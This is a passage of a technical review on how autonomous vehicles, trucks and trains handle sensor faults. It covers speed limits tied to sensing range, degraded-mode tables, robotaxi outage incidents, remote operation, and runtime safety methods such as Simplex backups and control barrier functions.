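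The software makes smaller errors if it allows for missed faults. With a detector that catches 70% of faults, about 3% of the readings without an alarm are still faulty. Lowering the better sensor's weight from 0.8 to about 0.49 to account for these readings reduces the error from 2.9 to about 2.2. A learned reliability estimate could reduce it further by lowering the weight only where the data looks doubtful, while the separate signal removes a sensor that has clearly failed.

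## Choosing between slowing down, stopping and handing over

Once the software stops using a faulty sensor, the remaining sensors may cover a shorter distance or fewer directions, or detect fewer kinds of object. The controller then needs rules for what the machine may still do. The simplest is a speed limit low enough that a vehicle can always stop within the distance its sensors cover.

### Speed and sensing range

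Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v when an obstacle comes into range. It travels vτ during the reaction time τ, then another v²/2a while braking with deceleration a. If the sensors detect obstacles up to a range R, the vehicle can stop in time as long as

vτ + v²/2a ≤ R

Solving for the speed gives the limit:

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

The table uses a reaction time of 1 second.

| Vehicle | Deceleration | Limit at R = 100 m | Limit at R = 40 m |
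|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | 4 m/s² | 88 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Train | 0.7 m/s² | 40 km/h | 25 km/h |

Cutting the range by 60% lowers the speed limit by only about 40%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Main-line trains run much faster than these limits because signals, not on-board sensors, keep the track ahead clear. The calculation matters for trains that run on sight, for example in a yard.

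R has to be the distance at which the remaining sensors reliably detect the least detectable object that matters, often a person. The reaction time τ has to include delays in the fault detector and the fusion network. Increasing τ from 1 to 2 seconds lowers the road vehicle's limit at 40 metres from 52 to 42 km/h. If another vehicle might approach at the same speed, each has half the range to stop in, which lowers the limit to 33 km/h with τ = 1 second.

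A fault can also occur while a vehicle is at full speed. A car doing 88 km/h needs about 74 metres and 3.6 seconds to slow to 52 km/h. Its last good scan covered 100 metres, so it has already checked the distance it needs to slow down for stationary obstacles. But a pedestrian can walk 5 metres in 3.6 seconds, which is enough to step off the kerb and into the car's path.

### From surviving capabilities to degraded modes

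A mode table extends this calculation to a vehicle's other needs, such as a view to the side. The example below is for an automated truck on a port's access road, with a normal limit of 80 km/h and a hard shoulder on the right. The distances come from the formula, with τ = 1 second and a = 4 m/s², and the other values are illustrative.

| Mode | What must still work | Entry | Exit to a lower mode | Recovery to a higher mode |
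|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, up to 80 km/h | Detection of a person 84 m ahead, view to both sides, position in lane | All checks pass | Range below 84 m, or left view lost | None needed |
| Slow, up to 50 km/h | Detection 38 m ahead, view to the right, position in lane | Range between 38 and 84 m, or left view lost | Range below 38 m, or only one sensor left on the right | Range above 92 m and left view back, both for 60 seconds |
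| Pull over, up to 20 km/h | Detection 10 m ahead, view to the right, position in lane | Exit condition of the slow mode | Range below 10 m, or right view or lane position lost | Remote staff check the sensors |
| Stop in lane | Brakes | Exit condition of the pull-over mode | None | A technician clears the truck |

The recovery range of 92 metres is deliberately higher than the 84 metres at which the truck leaves normal mode. With a single threshold, a sensor whose range hovered around it would make the truck speed up and slow down repeatedly. The waiting time also prevents repeated switching. Without it, the port truck could have changed mode each time its overheated LiDAR started working again.

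Automatic recovery suits faults with a known, temporary cause. A LiDAR that someone has knocked out of line needs recalibration first.

The truck pulls over when only one sensor on its right side still works, because it needs that sensor to check the shoulder. If it waited for that sensor to fail, it could only stop in its lane. A sequence of fallback modes works only if each mode leaves enough sensing for the manoeuvre that follows.

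Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, report that earlier research uses the term "restricted operational domain" for the part of a vehicle's operational design domain that remains after a fault. Other researchers have adapted the concept to remotely driven trains.

### Pulling over without the necessary sensors

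A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 lists three types: braking in a straight line, stopping within the lane, and stopping on the shoulder. The shoulder is usually the best place to stop, but reaching it requires the most sensing.

*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), from Keio University, examines which manoeuvres a car can still make on a motorway after several sensors fail. The simulated car has one LiDAR, eight radars and four cameras. The researchers listed which sensors supply each piece of information that a manoeuvre needs, then worked out what the car should do if that information is missing. They assume the shoulder is on the right.

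| Information lost | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| Lane markings, which only the two forward cameras detect | Brake in a straight line |
| The shoulder, or traffic in the right lane | Stop in its lane |
| Traffic ahead or behind | Stop, but allow for a vehicle it cannot detect |

Straight-line braking is a poor option on a bend. Braking from 90 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 78 metres, and on a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres the car would end up about 3 metres off its path, almost a lane width. A map and inertial data might guide it round the curve while it brakes, but the study's model does not include satellite positioning.

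If both LiDAR and radar fail in some direction, the software places an imaginary vehicle in the blind area. An imaginary vehicle ahead stands still where the last real one was, or 200 metres away if there was none. One behind approaches at the speed limit. One in a neighbouring lane keeps pace with the car, which rules out moving into that lane. The software then calculates the time to a collision with each real or imaginary vehicle and chooses a deceleration between 0 and 6 m/s².

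The researchers tested three cases in the CARLA simulator:

- **Rear sensors lost.** The car was doing 79 km/h, and another was approaching undetected at 108 km/h from 50 metres behind. A simple rule that braked constantly at 4 m/s² led to a rear-end collision. The new strategy held the car's speed until slower traffic ahead forced it to brake, and began the final stop only after five seconds. The following driver had time to react, and the cars did not collide.
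- **Front sensors lost.** The car paused its braking three times because a real vehicle was close behind. It stopped only 1.3 metres short of the imaginary vehicle ahead.
- **Left-side sensors lost.** The car could still check the lane to its right. It waited 7.5 seconds for a gap, changed lanes twice and stopped on the shoulder.

The margin in the front-sensor case may be even smaller, because the simulation counted the car as stopped once it had slowed to 2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 0.3 to 1 metre at the decelerations the strategy uses. The researchers also question whether a car should risk a collision with a real vehicle behind it to avoid an imaginary one ahead.

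In the rear-sensor case, the good result depends on the following driver reacting two seconds after the car announces its manoeuvre on an external display. Only this case included a simpler strategy for comparison. All the failures were complete, and the software had correct information about them from the start, so the tests do not cover partial failures, such as a muddy lens, or faults the software misses.

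Choosing which manoeuvres to permit based on what information has been lost should also work for port trucks, although their lower speeds and different road layout require different thresholds. Trains, unlike trucks, cannot pull over.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop safely. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line. They concluded that braking this way could be unsafe because of the risk of a rear-end collision.

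The danger on a level crossing is a train that cannot stop in time. At 100 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second, a train needs about 580 metres to stop. A 16-metre truck has to travel 26 metres to clear a 10-metre-wide crossing, which takes 4.5 seconds at 21 km/h. It should therefore start to cross only if its sensors show 26 metres of clear road beyond the near edge of the crossing. If a sensor fails during those 4.5 seconds, the truck should normally keep going.

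A road tunnel may have no shoulder, and a stopped vehicle can block the way for emergency services. Driving out at 50 km/h takes 72 seconds per kilometre. During that time the vehicle needs lane markings or the tunnel walls to guide it, because position estimates from inertial and wheel data drift. A truck with a doubtful sensor should stop before the tunnel if there is a safe place.

A vessel in a shipping channel needs active control even to stay in one place, because a current of 0.5 m/s carries a drifting vessel 30 metres a minute. Holding position requires propulsion and a reliable position measurement, and the vessel may have lost that measurement. Anchoring requires suitable depth and space, and may block the channel for others. Moving slowly to a waiting area can be safer if radar and cameras still show the banks and other traffic.

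Engineers can mark such places on the vehicle's map as no-stopping zones. Before entering a zone, the controller checks that it has enough sensing left to get through, with some margin for another fault. This check depends on knowing the vehicle's position.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis stalled, and an ambulance was among the vehicles held up. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

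Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the San Francisco outage and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

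According to the city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit heading for a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

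Waymo's filing mentions no sensor failure. By its account, the cars recognised the dark traffic signals in the vast majority of cases, but staff could not keep up with their requests for confirmation. Waiting for confirmation may be sensible for one car, but hundreds of cars were following the same rule. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often.

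Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The company said that some had drained their batteries while idling in heavy congestion (箫雨, 2026, *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*). These accounts do not mention a sensor failure either.

The cause is less clear in Wuhan, China, where Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into stopped cars. Some passengers could open the doors but hesitated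 to step into heavy traffic (GDN Online).

EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, while unnamed industry insiders suggested that a built-in safety response had stopped the cars. The investigation was still open on 3 April, when Cheng (2026) published *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*. None of these reports mentions a failed sensor. Because so many cars stopped on the same evening, a problem in something they shared, such as a network or central software, seems more likely than separate faults in their cameras or LiDARs.

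These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how robotaxis respond to sensor loss, but they show what happens when many vehicles stop in traffic. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. The same could be true in a port if a whole fleet stopped.

### Remote operators and takeover time

Remote staff can assist a vehicle or drive it. In remote assistance, they give guidance to the vehicle's software, for example by confirming that it may cross a junction, while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, they steer and brake the vehicle themselves.

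Neither is fast enough to replace the vehicle's own emergency response, so the vehicle has to slow down by itself before asking for help. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, understand the scene and act. At 52 km/h, the vehicle travels 143 metres in that time, but its remaining sensors may cover only 40 metres. If τ in the speed formula were 10 seconds, the speed limit at that range would be 14 km/h.

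A human on board does not guarantee a quick takeover either, as the grounding of the ferry Marco Polo showed.

Staffing adds another delay when many vehicles need help at once. With one operator for every four vehicles, as at Fernride, the operator can manage a single fault. If interference stops all four and each takes two minutes to sort out, the last one waits six minutes for help. Fleet operators therefore need to plan staffing for faults that affect the whole fleet, not only for the average number of requests.

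The connection can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, though Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. Brettin and colleagues consider a fully reliable connection practically impossible because the vehicle manufacturer does not control the mobile network.

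They also identify a circular dependency. A vehicle calls a remote operator when it reaches a situation its own software cannot handle, such as a construction site. If the connection then fails, the same software has to stop the vehicle safely in that situation. A truck that asks for help because it has lost its LiDAR faces a similar problem, since it has to stop without LiDAR if the connection drops. The operator also depends on the truck's cameras, so remote driving can help after a LiDAR fault but not if the cameras have failed.

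Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, using a dedicated, separate on-board system. This limits how far remote operators can extend a vehicle's operational design domain. The separate system also departs from ISO 23793-1, which makes the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition part of the automated driving system. The proposal is a concept with a worked example and has not been tested as a system, but its central condition is sound because safety does not depend on a network that may fail.

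### Fixed rules or judgement in context

A mode table is predictable. Engineers can test every row, and dispatchers can learn what a stopped truck will do next. Fixed rules also make it easier to prove that a backup controller will keep the vehicle safe. But nobody can list every situation in advance, and a truck that stops because a rule requires it may block an ambulance.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, propose LLM-RCO, which uses a large language model that can also interpret images. The system takes control when part of the camera image is missing. The model uses earlier frames to infer what the missing area might contain, then plans a short series of actions, each with a condition. The vehicle can keep moving, or stop, observe and move on. Before each action, a rule-based check compares the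 current image with the condition, and the system replans if they no longer match. The model also sets control limits to suit the weather and traffic.

LLM-RCO was tested in CARLA by hiding one kind of object at a time from the cameras. The table shows driving scores for InterFuser, a network that combines camera and LiDAR data, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. With nothing hidden, InterFuser scored 71.3.

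| Hidden objects | InterFuser alone | With LLM-RCO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 27.4 ± 3.4 | 30.7 ± 5.5 |
| Stop signs | 21.2 ± 5.7 | 21.2 ± 6.8 |
| Pedestrians | 15.1 ± 6.5 | 20.0 ± 4.8 |
| Bicycles | 36.5 ± 6.9 | 41.8 ± 7.0 |

The gains are small compared with the variation over three runs, and even the best score is well below the score with nothing hidden. The baseline is a network that keeps driving using the damaged images, not a fixed rule for slowing down or stopping, so the comparison cannot show that judgement in context is better than a good mode table.

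The way the test hides objects probably helps the language model too. Software tracks each pedestrian and covers them with a mask, so unlike mud on a lens, the mask reveals where the pedestrian is through its position and movement.

These scores also exclude the model's computing time. In a separate test with a 30-minute limit that included computing time, the combined system completed 41% to 56% of the route on average, compared with 99% for InterFuser with nothing hidden. InterFuser alone was about as slow with hidden objects, so the language model was not the only cause. GPT-4o-mini is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model may judge hazards better, but a truck would still need a safe response while waiting for its answer.

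The most useful result for choosing between the two approaches comes from a test that added LLM-RCO's parts one at a time to another driving network, TransFuser. When two-wheelers were hidden, inferring hazards and planning actions raised the driving score from 5.0 to 15.3. Adding the rule-based check raised it to 26.5, the largest single gain. This favours combining fixed rules, which set the maximum speed and the no-stopping zones, with context-aware software that chooses among the remaining options. The Keio strategy works similarly without a language model, because its rules respond to the surrounding traffic.

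### Redundancy for what comes after the fault

The choice of degraded mode also affects which spare sensors a vehicle needs. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (November 2026), Ferreira and Fallahi argue that how much redundancy is necessary depends on more than the fault. Designers first have to decide whether the vehicle should continue driving in a degraded mode or only come to a safe stop, and then work out which capabilities must survive.

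Their model sets a minimum level for each capability, relative to a healthy reference vehicle. For perception, the minimum is 0.70 for degraded driving but only 0.50 for a safe stop. It checks these levels separately for the front, rear, left and right, because good sensing behind a vehicle cannot make up for a blind spot in front.

Ferreira and Fallahi applied the model to a hypothetical vehicle with eight sensors. The vehicle failed six of the directional checks under the original policy, which required it to keep driving after any sensor fault. The worst shortfall, 0.13, was in measuring the speed of objects ahead after a radar failure in fog. With the same hardware, the vehicle passed once the policy required only a safe stop after a complete failure of its cameras, LiDARs or radars.

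The argument is a convincing way to organise design decisions. It explains why the number of sensors is a poor guide to safety, and why designers should agree on a mode table before choosing the hardware. The numbers are less informative because the researchers chose the sensor capabilities and thresholds themselves for illustration.

The model also leaves out the cost of stopping, including towing, interrupted work and idle fleets. Its cheapest design merges part of the rear LiDAR's function into the front one and saves about 5.5% of lifecycle cost, but it relies on a policy that stops the vehicle after more kinds of sensor fault. If the modelled hardware costs €200,000 over a truck's life and each stop in a terminal lane costs €1,000, eleven extra stops would cancel the saving. The port truck with the overheated LiDAR could reach that number in three runs, at four dropouts per run.

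## Backup controllers and safety filters under sensor faults

A mode table limits speed and manoeuvres, but a learned controller may not keep to them, and engineers cannot check its response to every possible input. Runtime assurance places a simpler, verified program between the learned controller and the vehicle's brakes, steering and motor. The program monitors the vehicle while it drives and overrides unsafe commands. It also needs sensor data, so one fault can corrupt the data that both the program and the learned controller use.

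### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. A complex controller does the normal work but is unverified. A safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify formally. A decision module chooses which controller runs the machine. On a port truck, the complex controller would be the learned driving software, and the safety controller might only be able to brake.

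The decision module uses the truck's state, here its position and speed. A state is admissible if it violates no safety condition, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep every later state admissible. If a truck is heading for a wall half a metre away at 36 km/h, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but not recoverable because it cannot brake in time.

Suppose the truck is at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, and the safety controller brakes with deceleration a. The state is recoverable if

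d ≥ v²/2a

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), braking at 4 m/s², the truck needs 12.5 metres to stop. The decision module has to act earlier than that, because the learned controller stays in charge until the next check. If the module checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², then by the next check the truck could be 1 metre closer to the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s, and it would need 13 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the backup controller once the distance is below 14 metres. At 13 metres the truck can still stop, but if the learned controller accelerates for another tenth of a second, the truck hits the wall at about 10 km/h. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the switching distance rises to about 17 metres.

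Abdi and colleagues describe the same rule in general form. The decision module predicts what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the prediction contains an inadmissible state, the module switches to the safety controller immediately.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe again, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. A truck with an unlatched system could alternate between braking and accelerating near the safety boundary.

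The main example is Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets that prevents crashes into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the jet went into a dive. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" here was a human, but the method is the same because the backup does not depend on how the primary controller works.

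### When the backup uses the wrong state

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Abdi and colleagues extend it to cover operating system crashes. In their version, the safety controller writes its command first, and the decision module replaces it with the complex controller's command only if that command is safe. If the software crashes before the replacement, the safe command is still in place, and a hardware timer restarts the computer. But they assume that "Faults do not alter sensor readings".

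The braking truck can crash if that assumption fails. Suppose a faulty LiDAR overstates every distance by 5 metres. The decision module switches to the safety controller at a measured 14 metres, when the wall is really 9 metres away. The truck needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 19 km/h, even though the decision module and the safety controller both worked as designed.

A backup controller that acts on wrong data can cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed inertial navigation system must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore forbid automatic recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

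That rule works for a jet because the pilot keeps flying. On a driverless truck, disabling the backup would leave the learned controller in charge with the same bad data. The truck needs a final backup that requires very little information, such as braking along the last trusted path. Stopping from 36 km/h takes 2.5 seconds, and in that time an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² adds only about 3 centimetres to the position error. The truck can therefore follow the path without outside signals, but it cannot detect anyone who steps into the way.

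None of this works unless the decision module is warned that the data is bad. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, still proposes a Simplex layer as the runtime protection for learned systems. It recommends that perception software report an "unknown" or degraded status when observations are missing, instead of passing on a guess.

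### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt, because the truck drives normally until the moment it brakes hard. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. A safety filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller requested.

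For the braking truck, a suitable function is h = d − v²/2a, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the learned controller requests an acceleration u, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table gives the limit for a truck at 10 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 m | 15 m | +2 m/s² |
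| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking always satisfies the condition here. More complicated machines may have states that look safe but from which no command within the limits of the motor and brakes satisfies the condition. Backup control barrier functions avoid this problem by simulating the backup controller from the current state. The state counts as safe only if the simulated machine reaches a known safe set, such as standstill, within a fixed time and without violating a constraint on the way.

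### A margin for bounded errors

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on barrier functions assumes the filter has the exact state. If the filter has only an estimate whose error has a known limit, it can apply the barrier condition to the worst state within that limit.

Suppose the truck's distance estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres and its speed estimate by up to 0.5 m/s. If the estimates are 22.5 metres and 10 m/s, the wall could be as close as 20.5 metres and the speed as high as 10.5 m/s. The truck would then need 13.8 metres to stop, so h could be as low as 6.7 metres instead of 10. The highest permitted acceleration falls from 0 to −1.4 m/s², so the truck has to brake where exact data would have let it keep its speed.

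Van Wijk and colleagues work out such margins for backup barrier functions, where the error also affects the simulation of the backup controller. If the initial error is at most δ, the error after a simulated time τ is at most

δ · e^(Lτ)

where L limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart. With δ = 10 centimetres and a braking time of 2.5 seconds, the bound is 1.2 metres for L = 1 per second but almost 15 metres for L = 2. They warn that this general bound can be impractical.

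Their main result is a proof that if the estimate satisfies the tightened conditions, there is always a command within the machine's limits that keeps the true state safe. The proof assumes bounded measurement noise, an estimator with a known error limit, a backup controller that tolerates estimation errors, and an exact model of the machine's motion. The researchers tested the method in simulation.

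In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) propose a barrier function that can be designed without knowing the size of the uncertainty in advance, which helps when engineers have no reliable figure for the error. Even with this method, no stopping distance is long enough if a distance reading can be wrong by any amount.

Margins handle noise and small biases better than faults. A 3-metre bias in a satellite receiver exceeds a 2-metre error limit, and a limit wide enough to cover every possible fault would prevent the truck from moving between container stacks.

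### One constraint for each possible fault

A safety filter can account for which sensors might be faulty instead of widening the margin. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of fault patterns, each of which is a set of sensors that could fail together. For each pattern, a separate Kalman filter estimates the system's state from the noisy readings of the remaining sensors. Each estimate gives a barrier condition, and the controller looks for a command that satisfies all of them. Such a command is safe whichever listed pattern has occurred, so the controller does not have to identify the fault.

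Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. Suppose a truck between two container stacks has two satellite receivers, A and B, and a LiDAR that locates it on a map. If the estimate without A puts the truck 1 metre left of centre and the estimate without B puts it 1 metre right, the first requires steering right and the second requires steering left.

The method resolves the conflict with another Kalman filter that leaves out both suspect sensors. If the LiDAR alone puts the truck 0.9 metres left of centre, the estimate without B differs from this position by almost 2 metres. The method discards that estimate, which relied on receiver A, and the truck steers right. If conflicts remain after all such comparisons, the method drops the estimate that fits its own sensors' readings worst, and repeats this until some command is acceptable.

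With m patterns, the method needs m filters for the estimates and m(m − 1)/2 for the comparisons. If any one of the port truck's seven LiDARs might fail, it needs 7 + 21 = 28 filters. Covering all 127 combinations of failed LiDARs would take 8,128 filters, many of which would have too little data to work with. The sensors left after removing those in any two patterns must still be enough to determine the state.

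The barrier function is a neural network. Training penalises it for marking unsafe states as safe, and for including states from which no command satisfies the conditions. In a driving simulation, a robot with two satellite receivers and an inertial unit had to pass a pedestrian while one receiver's data was false. The robot with the fault-tolerant function stayed clear of the pedestrian, while a robot with an ordinary neural barrier function hit them. In a second simulation, a spacecraft with the fault-tolerant function kept its distance from another despite false position data, while the ordinary function failed.

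These tests were easier than they sound because Zhang and colleagues falsified only the duplicate reading of each coordinate, so a complete set of correct readings was always available. The safety proof requires the training penalty to be exactly zero and the spacing between training samples to shrink towards zero. In the robot test, the penalty fell towards zero and the spacing was 0.125 units, so the proof does not strictly cover the trained network.

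### Later work on unknown faults

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of patterns with a maximum number s of faulty sensors. Any s sensors may be faulty, and their data may be wrong in any way, including deliberately. The controller finds every state that is consistent with the recent commands and with the readings of all but s sensors, and applies the barrier condition to each one.

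If a satellite receiver puts the truck 40 metres from a wall, LiDAR puts it 25 metres away, and either reading might be wrong, the truck has to drive as if the distance were 25 metres. When up to s sensors may be faulty, the controller can identify the correct state only if the remaining sensors still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed. If every sensor measures the full position, handling one fault takes three sensors and handling two takes five.

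Checking every combination quickly becomes too slow. Seven sensors with up to two faults give 21 combinations, but 20 sensors with up to five give 15,504. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a cautious bound on the barrier condition without working out all the plausible states. This is much faster, but it may rule out commands that would have been safe. The method applies only to linear systems with an exact model and assumes that healthy sensors have no noise. Every real LiDAR and receiver has some noise, so the method would need an added margin on a truck.

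A controller can use a map to check its position estimates. In *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculate what the LiDAR should measure at each estimated position and discard estimates that do not match the real scan. If the scan itself might be false, their software leaves out one sector at a time until the rest fits the map. This worked for a simulated delivery drone, but it assumes an attacker can falsify only a sector of about 8 degrees, whereas rain or a failing laser can spoil the whole scan.

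### Backups for missed obstacles

The methods above deal mainly with errors in the vehicle's own position and speed. When the perception network misses a pedestrian, the controller has no measurement of that person, not even an inaccurate one, so a backup for this failure has to detect obstacles itself.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on, adds a simple LiDAR detector without machine learning. Geometry guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

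y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the detection program. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it detects a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres away. By the stopping formula in the previous section, with a 1-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle can then drive at up to 43 km/h. If the learned network misses a dangerous obstacle, the backup stops the vehicle.

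The backup has no information about lanes, so it also stops for harmless obstacles beside the road. Synergistic Simplex gives the backup the learned network's lane markings, so the vehicle brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, with a learned driving network that behaved as if the road were empty. They ran each design ten times per scenario.

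| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The backup can also send information in the other direction, passing the position of the missed obstacle to the learned planner, which may steer around it. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs this way. The researchers have not yet tested both links together.

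Safety standards generally prohibit a verified backup from relying on unverified learned output. Bansal and colleagues argue that a backup may use such output if the function producing it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, so an obstacle-detection fault alone still cannot cause a collision when the backup uses lane detection.

The risk rises if both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a backup, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the backup. With both faults present, the probabilities of an accident are

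- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)
- no backup: f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁)

With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. This matters because double faults may not be rare. In the tests, one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. If each function fails 1% of the time, independent faults coincide 0.01% of the time. If every fault comes from fog on the lens that disables both functions, they coincide 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

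The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and no sensor failures. A LiDAR that loses some of its beams could have a larger k. If k doubled, the system would detect the half-metre obstacle only within 15 metres, and the safe speed would fall from 43 to 28 km/h. The vehicle would not slow down unless the backup received a signal that beams had been lost.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

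*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two monitors. A function monitor compares several learned detectors within a zone around the car that grows with its speed, and excludes any detector that the majority contradicts. An anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, the system switches to a simple LiDAR program that groups points and matches the groups to shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A remote control centre can also intervene.

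The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, the LiDAR network detected no vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because, with only two networks, no majority could settle the disagreement.

In the second test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. The team then retrained the detector on the recorded data. After that, the detector recognised the person and the monitor no longer intervened, which left the response to the normal driving software.

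The tests were qualitative, without error rates, and the team has not yet validated the switch to the LiDAR program. That program could help after a camera fault, but a LiDAR fault would disable it just when the car needs a backup. A person lying down also may not match a cylinder, so the program should treat any group of points it cannot classify as an obstacle.

### Checking signals in a shunting yard

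As part of the German project KI-LOK, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated an autonomous train in a shunting yard, where a learned network read the signals from real video images. They added two runtime checks. A certificate checker used conventional image processing to look for the expected features of each signal, such as its outline, and rejected detections it could not confirm. A safety shield used a map of the signals to ignore detections where there was no signal, and stopped the train if the network found nothing where a signal should be.

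Each row of the table covers 500 simulated runs. A run counts as safe if no situation arose that could have led to an accident.

| Protection | Safe runs | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The unprotected train was perfectly safe because it hardly moved. The network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, and the train stopped at the first one. Both protections got the train moving, but adding the checker to the shield made it less safe. The difference over 500 runs was far larger than chance could explain.

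The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. In the dangerous runs, the network correctly classified a signal as "proceed", the signal then changed to "stop", and the checker rejected the network's correct "stop" detection. The shield did not intervene because the network had already detected a signal at that position, and the train ran past the stop signal.

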